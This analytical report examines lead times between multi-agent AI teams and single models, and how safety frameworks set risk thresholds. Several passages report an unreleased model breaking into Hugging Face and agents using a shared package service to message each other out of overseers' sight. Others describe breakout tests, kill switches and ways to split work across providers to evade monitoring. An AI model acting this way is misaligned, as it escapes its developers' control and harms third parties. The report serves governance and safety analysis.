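The ARC-AGI results show how far off a forecast based on a plausible rate of price decline can be. At the tenfold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the cost of the low-compute o3 result would have taken 2.6 years to fall from \$200 to 49 cents a task, so a forecaster would have expected a match at that price in the summer of 2027. Gemini 3 Pro scored within one puzzle of the o3 result in November 2025. For Poetiq's scaffold, which cost 38 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro alone, the same rate gives 19 months.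 GPT-5.2 Thinking nearly matched the scaffold's score in three weeks, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't state its cost per puzzle.

ARC Prize calculates that the cost of scoring about 88% on ARC-AGI-1 fell roughly 390-fold in a year. At that rate, a team costing 30 times as much as one agent would have a lead time of only seven months. Forecasters generally shouldn't expect costs to fall this fast elsewhere. ARC Prize says the preview model that set the starting price used "near-max resources", so that price was unusually high, and several leading developers were competing to improve on this test.

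### Curves in place of single scores

A forecaster could estimate the fall in cost more reliably by testing old and new models at many budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did this for up to 12 models on seven tests. The researchers, most of them at AISI, used the same simple scaffold for every run and capped each run at between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the test. When the context grew too long, the model replaced older parts with a summary. It could also submit new answers after its first, and in some runs it was told whether its last answer was right.

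For each run $i$, let $s_i$ be its final score and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The average over $N$ runs after $t$ tokens is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \leq t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \leq t)$ is 1 if the run had reached its score by then and 0 otherwise. Plotting $S(t)$ gives a curve of performance against compute. Since it credits a run with the best answer it ever submitted, the curve is somewhat generous when nobody is available to pick that answer out.

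The table shows how much the curves rose between the largest budget testers typically use and the largest McFadyen and colleagues allowed. The last column shows the effect of splitting the same total budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one, assuming someone could always recognise the best attempt.

| Test | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain from larger budget | Gain from splitting it ten ways |
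|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, contributed only 12 problems, so its figures are rough. On TerminalBench and a set of 71 hacking challenges, every model was still improving at the largest budget, so those scores are lower bounds on what the models could do with more compute.

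Newer models usually gained more from large token budgets, so a test with a small budget can miss much of the difference between generations. Suppose an old model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 40% with 10 million, while its successor scores 40% and 60%. The gain is 10 points at 1 million tokens and 20 points at 10 million. The successor also needs only a tenth as many tokens to score 40%. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide shared range.

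The results from McFadyen and colleagues fit poorly with the cost formula, which treats progress as a fall in the cost of reaching the same score. Newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six tests where the researchers examined this, and solved them more reliably on five. The number of tokens needed per solved task fell clearly on only four, the exceptions being FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The formula also can't measure progress to a score that the old model couldn't reach at any budget, such as 60%, because there is no earlier cost to compare with.

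On all five tests in the table, newer models also tended to gain less from separate attempts. At the maximum FrontierMath budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Each trend is based on six models, and independent attempts are only the simplest kind of team. Still, the trends suggest that one long run of a current model may now be a better preview of its successor than many short runs at the same total cost.

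### The gain measured in training compute

Before reasoning models made large inference budgets common, researchers proposed measuring the benefit of a scaffold in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$ alone and $p^*$ with a scaffold. If a model without the scaffold would need training compute $C'$ to score $p^*$, then

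$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 10 means the scaffold improved performance as much as training with 10 times the compute would. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 10 for a scaffold that lets copies of a model share a programming task, using about 80 times the usual inference compute. The gain was more than 26 for a system that generated 100 solutions to a maths problem and had a trained checker choose one, using about 200 times the usual inference compute. Under MIRI's later ratio, 80 times the inference compute would be equivalent to about 23 times the training compute, which is consistent with the first estimate of more than 10.

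A forecaster can turn such a gain into a lead time by estimating how long developers take to increase training compute by that much. According to an older estimate, the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about two and a half years. Better training methods would shorten this time by getting more out of each unit of compute.

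These gains describe models from 2023 on particular tests. Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other researchers' published scores and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most are lower bounds, because the comparison was with a larger model that still did worse than a smaller one with the scaffold. They also warn that the gain may change as models grow, so a gain of 10 for one model may not hold for its successor.

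### Two forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published forecasts that can now be compared with events. They predicted scores from release dates in two steps. First they fitted a straight line to the rising Elo ratings of leading models, which come from people comparing pairs of chatbot answers. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from those ratings to test scores:

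$$z = a_0 + a_1 t, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1 z)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the release date, $z$ the rating and $y$ the predicted score. On past data, the method's typical error for leading models was about 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. Some of these trial forecasts covered only about two months, so they give little evidence of the method's accuracy over a year.

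Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for each of two tests. The low-elicitation forecast assumed a simple scaffold with three tools and no repeated attempts. The high-elicitation forecast also used the best published results, many of which came from specialised scaffolds with more compute. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of software problems with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

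| Test | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench, a hacking test | 55% | 66% |

They also forecast a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering where a score of 1 matches human experts. They made no high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because nobody had published suitable results.

GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified in December 2025, 26 points above the low forecast and 7 below the high one. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the scaffold, so the test conditions are uncertain. It also gives no scores for Cybench or RE-Bench, which leaves only one benchmark to compare. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the effect of training models to reason for longer.

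The preview argument predicts a result in this direction. In February 2025, scores with specialised scaffolds were a better guide to the following year's models than scores with simple scaffolds. But a high forecast will also be more accurate whenever progress speeds up for any reason, and the spread of reasoning models probably sped it up here.

### Mathematics as a hard case

In September 2026, a very large team of agents solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics, which had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

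OpenAI started the effort on 1 September and assigned agents to all the open Millennium Prize problems and several other problems. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. It asked some groups to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations never break down and others to prove that they can. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours.

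After that success, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. During the run, they also replaced the model with a version that had been trained further. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a formal version of the proof.

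The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent if 10,000 agents shared them equally. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost \$15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about \$6.5 million, or \$650 per agent.

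A month later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The two results do not support the conclusion that one model could now do what had taken 10,000 agents a month earlier, or a lead time of one month.

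The problems were different. A model that makes progress on about 9% of a long list of open problems may be solving the easier ones, and none of those solutions shows that it could have settled Navier–Stokes alone. A single prompt also doesn't necessarily mean a single agent, because one prompt can start a lead agent that calls on hundreds of others. If OpenAI used the same model both times, the results compare two ways of running that model and provide no evidence about its successor. It is also unclear what counts as the same model, because OpenAI was still training the September model when it announced the proof.

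OpenAI also published no smaller runs on Navier–Stokes for comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 1,000 agents would have been enough, or how far one agent would have got with the same 130 billion tokens. The agents had human help too. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, who chose where to concentrate the effort.

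The cost formula gives a very wide range of lead times for this case. For a single agent to solve a problem of similar difficulty for about \$650, the cost would have to fall 10,000-fold, which would take four years if costs fell tenfold a year. But returns to extra agents diminish, as Naam argues, and Ord estimates that 10,000 agents are equivalent to one agent with only 100 to 600 times the tokens. That would reduce the lead time to between two and three years at the same rate. At the rate Noam Brown guesses, the full 10,000-fold fall would take six months to a year.

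A clean test would need a problem that a team has solved but whose solution remains secret. An experimenter could give the problem to each new model, running as a single agent with a fixed budget, and record which model is the first to solve it. Navier–Stokes is no longer suitable because later models can learn the published proof.

### Errors in measured lead times

Published teams are a biased sample. If 20 groups each build a team and only the most successful one publishes, its score probably includes some luck, so later single agents will take longer to match that score than to match the team's true ability. Luck can also make the measured delay shorter, because the delay ends when the first of many new models matches the team's score, and that model may have been lucky too. Running both the team and that model again on new questions would remove most of this bias.

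Incomplete results can mislead in the same way. When ARC Prize first tested o3 at high effort, the model returned answers to 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. Harder puzzles took longer and were more likely to return no answer, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. It later published a score of 60.8%. A forecaster using the early figure would have concluded that o3 had passed the preview's low-compute result.

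Leaked answers can make a lead time look too long or too short. If the team's model trained on the test, as o3-preview partly did, later models have to match an inflated score. If the answers spread online after the team's result, later models may match it from memory. ARC Prize's official puzzles are also at some risk of leaking, because testers have sent them to commercial models through the developers' servers. Partial work on an unsolved problem can leak too. OpenAI could not rule out that data from other mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, though it thought this unlikely and the proofs differ considerably.

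Lead times can also differ greatly between tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to score 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028, 22 months later, with low elicitation. For Cybench, the dates were December 2026 and June 2027, six months apart. They suspected that the gap on Cybench was small because few people had tried to build good scaffolds for it. A short expected lead time may therefore mean only that nobody has built a strong team for that task, in which case the team's score is a poor guide to how well the next model could do.

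## Setting risk thresholds for systems of several agents

A lead time helps forecasters guess when a single model will match today's team of agents. People who set risk thresholds also have to consider that today's team may already be dangerous and that someone will build another team from the next model.

### Three things a threshold can measure

A developer can apply a threshold to a model working alone, to the best team anyone can build from that model now, or to that team plus a margin for the next model. This choice can determine whether a system counts as safe. In an invented example, a developer has promised extra safeguards once a score on a test of dangerous abilities reaches 60. Today's model scores 35 alone and 55 in a team. The next model will score 55 alone, as the preview argument predicts.

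| System | If a team still adds 20 points | If a team adds only 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model alone | 35 | 35 |
| Today's best team | 55 | 55 |
| Next model alone | 55 | 55 |
| Next model's best team | 75 | 65 |

A developer who tested only single agents would find both models below the threshold of 60 and add no safeguards. Testing a team built from today's model wouldn't change that decision, because the team scores 55. But a team built from the next model exceeds the threshold, whether or not the advantage of teams has shrunk.

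Let $T$ be the threshold and $A_{\text{next}}$ the number of points a team will add to the next model. If the next model alone matches today's team, a developer who wants to act one generation ahead has to act when

$$\text{today's team score} \geq T - A_{\text{next}}.$$

In the example, that means acting at 40 if a team will still add 20 points, and at 50 if it will add 10. Today's team has passed both thresholds, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the advantage is shrinking. If the team had scored 45, the developer would need to know, because that score is past the first threshold but not the second.

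The margin also depends on how often the developer tests. A developer that tests every new model in a team of agents before release needs a margin only for better scaffolds that people build later, while one that tests once a year must also allow for a year of new models.

Testers can't try every possible team, so "the best team" in practice means the best one they found. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of OpenAI's safety policy, points out that no small group of testers can draw out everything that internet users will after release, and concludes that thresholds should allow for the difference. A team's measured score is therefore a lower bound on what people can do even with today's model.

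### What the current rules cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The four capability thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, all describe "AI systems". A team of agents is an AI system in the ordinary sense, so this wording could cover a team's capabilities. But the policy has no separate rule for scaffolds or teams, and it doesn't specify how many agents or tokens testers should try.

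Two of the thresholds do involve money, which matters because teams of agents are expensive. One, for new chemical and biological weapons, depends on whether a well-resourced group of people could use the model in place of a scarce world-leading specialist. Anthropic's example of such a group has millions of dollars, which could also pay for a very large team of agents, perhaps even one like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team. A test of one agent on a small budget would not show what such a group could do.

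The other threshold concerns automated AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A team of agents that could do this at 20 times the cost wouldn't meet that condition, but if costs fell tenfold a year, it would in about seven months. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, which a team could do while it is still too expensive to meet the first condition.

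Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, and reserved 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced both with more general requirements that testers match the effort it expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to set a precise buffer.

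The old number would have been too small for large teams anyway. If the sixfold buffer referred to training compute, MIRI's ratio makes it equivalent to about $6^{1.4}$, or 12, times as much inference. A team that used more than 12 times the tokens of the tested agent could have exceeded the buffer before anyone trained a new model.

The first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since the February 2026 rewrite, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. The reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if customers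 can't access it. A company's largest teams of agents may well be running on such a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. The April 2025 version tells testers to use the best available scaffolds and treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. In principle, this covers the best team of agents that people can build now.

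OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the decision came after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. A month before the announcement, the Future of Life Institute had asked OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety.

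OpenAI refers to teams of agents most directly in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which 日本時事新聞 covers in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling models more strictly during research than after release. Models in research haven't finished their safety training, they take huge numbers of actions during training that nobody reviews one by one, and researchers sometimes run larger configurations than the public can, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

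This makes team size a factor in deciding which safeguards apply, but doesn't specify how many agents trigger them. OpenAI also uses teams in its own tests, where several of its strongest models work together to try to break out of the environment where it trains new ones.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set an "alert threshold" for each test, low enough to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Testers were to give the model the kind of scaffolding that people would probably build for it. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company has since added manipulation and misalignment to the framework.

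The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both today's systems and their successors. Developers who sign it agree to evaluate their riskiest models with state-of-the-art elicitation, adjusting the scaffold, tools and inference compute to match what likely misusers could achieve. They also agree to a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The code leaves the size of the margin to each developer, and the evidence on lead times offers little guidance for setting it.

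### How large a budget testers should allow

A rule that requires strong elicitation achieves little if testers stop the agent too soon. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment on this problem with the security company Irregular. Each organisation gave some of its private hacking tasks to models released before and during November 2025. AISI let an agent use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Software condensed the earlier part of each run so the model could keep track of its work within a fixed context.

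The recent models improved when given token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. Older models also improved with more tokens, but less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. To show why this matters for thresholds, it gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a rise of about five points per doubling. The model would be well below a 20% threshold at 2 million tokens but would reach it at about 14 million.

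The larger runs were inexpensive. A run with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about \$10 on average and never more than \$60. Irregular's runs cost between under \$1 for easy tasks and nearly \$100 for a few of the hardest. Testers pay much more in total because they run many tasks several times each, but an attacker may need only one success against one target.

Hacking also suits the simplest kind of team, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. Suppose one \$10 run has a 5% chance of succeeding against a particular target. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them cost \$200 and succeed at least once with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A developer who reported only the 5% would understate the risk, because almost anyone could afford the extra runs.

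Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts at \$10 each produce two successes, a success costs \$100. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A threshold could use the lowest cost per success across these budgets. It would then treat a team and a single agent alike, because the number of agents sharing the budget wouldn't matter.

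AISI could not measure exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the model. Models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used large budgets, which suggests that the model matters. The experiment gave agents longer runs but did not test teams, so several agents sharing the same 50 million tokens might have done better or worse.

The samples were also too small to estimate success rates precisely, and the results may not apply outside hacking. AISI mentions work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, suggesting that very large budgets help less on some software engineering tasks. This fits McFadyen and colleagues' later curves, which barely rose for SWE-Bench Pro at large budgets. No single budget suits every kind of task, but testers can keep raising the budget until the score levels off, and report the limit if it never does.

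### What happens to limits on training compute

Some regulators initially screen models by the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), instead of testing them for danger. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a US executive order, since rescinded, required reports on models above $10^{26}$. A developer can calculate this number before training starts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the AI Act, uses the legal compute thresholds, while its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on them.

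These limits assume that a model's training compute is a fair guide to what it can do. Toby Ord challenged that assumption in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} + 0.7 \times \text{extra inference compute}.$$

Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's limit, and runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference. The extra inference is equivalent to $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$ orders of magnitude of training compute. The model then performs roughly like one trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP, which would be far over the limit.

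A team of 10,000 agents probably wouldn't get that far, since Ord's later estimate equates it to one agent with only 100 to 600 times the usual tokens. Under his rule of thumb, that would take the $10^{24}$ model to between $10^{25.4}$ and $10^{25.9}$. The combined estimate is very rough, but it still puts the team above the EU's limit, even though the underlying model is well below that limit.

This matters to MIRI because its governance team proposes an international agreement with much lower limits. Training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need approval, and those above $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal. A separate limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP would apply to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote the analysis as a MIRI fellow and does not necessarily speak for the institute, concludes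 that extra inference weakens such limits but does not make them useless.

Ruiloba Portilla and Ord almost agree on the exchange rate. If saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, each order of magnitude of inference is worth $1/1.4$, or about 0.7, orders of magnitude of training. They differ on how much a small model can improve with more inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period he studied, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP might therefore stop improving long before it had used 10,000 times the usual inference.

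Ord had mentioned such plateaus, but he expected developers to push them back quickly. He pointed to o3, which OpenAI had shown using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla's data partly support him, since newer models could generally use more tokens before their performance stopped improving.

The figure of 1.4 is uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, Ruiloba Portilla reports that models with a tenth of the training compute of others needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score the others reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Using 1.2 instead of 1.4, 10,000 times the inference would be equivalent to about 2,000 times the training compute instead of 700. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with a way to choose among them, so its plateaus for single runs may not apply to even the simplest team.

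A fixed limit becomes less protective as inference gets cheaper. MIRI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold with a different way of averaging. At those rates, a run that costs \$1 million today would cost between \$14,000 and \$37,000 next year. Some of that fall comes from newer models, so costs would fall more slowly for someone limited to an old model because an agreement had stopped the training of better ones.

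Ord's most useful distinction for thresholds is between using extra inference when customers run a model and using it during development to produce training data for the next one. If each customer use takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so few people can afford the best performance and the new ability spreads slowly. Someone who rents a large team of agents is in this situation, which calls for a threshold on what teams can do now.

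When developers use the extra inference to train a successor, as in the loop of amplification and distillation, they use that compute only once and everyone who uses the new model benefits. Ord argues that this could happen inside a company without anyone outside knowing. He thought such training would count towards the EU's compute limit, but that the limit would bring oversight only once the company deployed the model, so he recommended that companies disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans. In this situation, a threshold needs a margin for the next model, and outsiders can't estimate that margin without some of this information.

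Ord considered fixing compute limits by adding a lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models whose training lets them use a lot of inference. He thought this would make the rules more complicated and their boundaries less clear. Counting inference toward the limit raises a deeper problem, because the same model would be above the limit when run in a large team of agents and below it otherwise. The law would then have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself.

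Ord had earlier written that extra inference would "derail" measures based on training compute, but by October 2025, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he wrote only that it could "potentially undermine" them. A compute limit can still help identify the models most worth testing, but being below it doesn't guarantee that a model will remain harmless in a team.

### Acting too late and acting too early

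Even if a team's score previews the next model's capability, it also indicates a risk that exists now. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is 60 and that a team scores 65 while its model alone scores 40. A developer who planned safeguards only for next year's model would be ignoring the people who can pay for the team today. They may be a few governments and large companies if a run costs \$5 million, but they include most criminals if it costs \$200, as in the hacking example.

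Developers can underestimate their own models even without this mistake. In remarks quoted by Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had misjudged what the model could do. According to 日本時事新聞, the model wrote files to an internal service for sharing software packages, using it as a message board between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The messages may not have been essential to the break-in, but a developer who tests agents one at a time can't assume they will stay separate when they have a shared place to write.

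Some team scores are poor forecasts of the next model's capability, so it would be a mistake to impose the strictest safeguards at once in response to every score. A team's score may depend on one member's private information, or single models may take longer than expected to catch up, as the released o3 did on ARC-AGI-1.

Safeguards use compute and can delay training. OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more compute, and Constantin reports that the company requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for about two weeks. If developers took such measures after every impressive multi-agent result, they would have fewer resources for the cases that deserved them, and staff might stop taking the warnings seriously.

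In a simple calculation, early safeguards are worth their cost $C$ if

$$pH > C,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the danger arrives before the developer would otherwise act, and $H$ is the harm the safeguards would prevent. If safeguards cost \$20 million and would prevent \$1 billion of harm, they are worthwhile at any probability above 2%. These numbers are invented too, and $H$ is very hard to estimate for a catastrophe. Still, when the possible harm is so much larger than the cost, a forecast can be wrong most of the time and still justify acting on it.

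The case for acting early is weaker when a developer loses little by waiting. If a safeguard takes a week to install and the next model is six months away, the developer can test that model first. But if a safeguard takes two years to build, the developer has to start work based on a forecast. Protecting model weights against the best-resourced attackers probably requires this kind of early start, since Anthropic describes its plans for it as "moonshot" research.

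This suggests using the two kinds of evidence for different decisions. A team that has crossed the threshold justifies immediate restrictions on the people who can run it, such as customer checks and monitoring of large parallel jobs. If the forecast is over the threshold but no team is, the developer should begin the safeguards that take longest and test the next model in teams before releasing it.

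OpenAI's August 2026 decision on Astra rested on weaker evidence than proof that the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI called its evidence "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*, the company triggered its safety procedures because it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability. Triggering safeguards when a dangerous ability can't be ruled out suits teams of agents well, since a tester can show that one team failed but not that every team would.

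Models with open weights, which anyone can download, need the largest margin. A company that keeps its weights private can retest an old model when someone invents a better way to organise agents, and can restrict access if the result is alarming. The developer of an open-weight model can't take back weights that people have downloaded, so its margin has to cover every scaffold that people might build for the model over the following years, as well as the falling price of running it.

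### Whether safeguards should apply to the model or the group

All these rules assess what people could do with a single model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has it. The paper's term for this is "patchwork AGI". If the paper is right, developers could test every agent, find each one safe and still miss the danger from the group.

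One proposal is to apply safeguards to the group itself. Agents would deal with one another inside controlled markets that are partly or completely sealed off from the rest of the economy. The markets would track each agent's reputation, keep records for auditors to inspect, and give people ways to intervene.

*The Wealth of Agents* has a harmless example of how a group can exceed a threshold that none of its members reach. Its specialists scored at most 35% on GAIA separately but 70% together. None would have come close to a 60% threshold applied to each agent. Applying that threshold to the best team would have flagged the group, but only if the testers had thought to combine those particular specialists.

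The usual reply is that a company can secure a model's weights because they are files and it can control who copies them. Groups of agents can form and dissolve in an afternoon, and nobody can register or inspect them all. Companies' policies reflect this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 that include the security of model weights and nine that set capability thresholds. The reply also applies to the specialists in *The Wealth of Agents*. They all ran on two OpenAI models, so OpenAI could have monitored or cut off every member without any rule about groups.

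Securing a model's weights protects less well against customers, who can build a dangerous team of agents through ordinary paid access. Ord also points out that extra inference changes how much stolen weights are worth. A thief who wanted to run the model for millions of users would still have to pay for all the inference, so stealing the weights would save little. But a thief with a few very valuable tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a weapon, could spend heavily on each one and get dangerous performance from a model that seemed too weak to need protection.

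A company that runs the models on its own computers has other ways to control groups of agents. OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs works at the level of the inference hardware and software, so it doesn't rely on each researcher's program having an off switch. It can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds, and this should work whether the job has one agent or thousands. After releasing a model, OpenAI also searches for misuse across several accounts at once, 日本時事新聞 reports. That makes it harder to hide a project by giving each agent a different account and a harmless-looking part of the work.

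These methods fail when the agents in a group run on models from different developers. If an attacker divides a plan among five companies' agents, each company sees only a fifth of it, and no company's model has crossed a threshold. Only the person who runs the scaffold sees every message. A law could make that person responsible for what the group does and require them to keep records, much as Tomašev and colleagues' markets would. Businesses with a reputation to protect would probably comply, but an attacker could run the scaffold on a private computer, outside any market, and keep no records.
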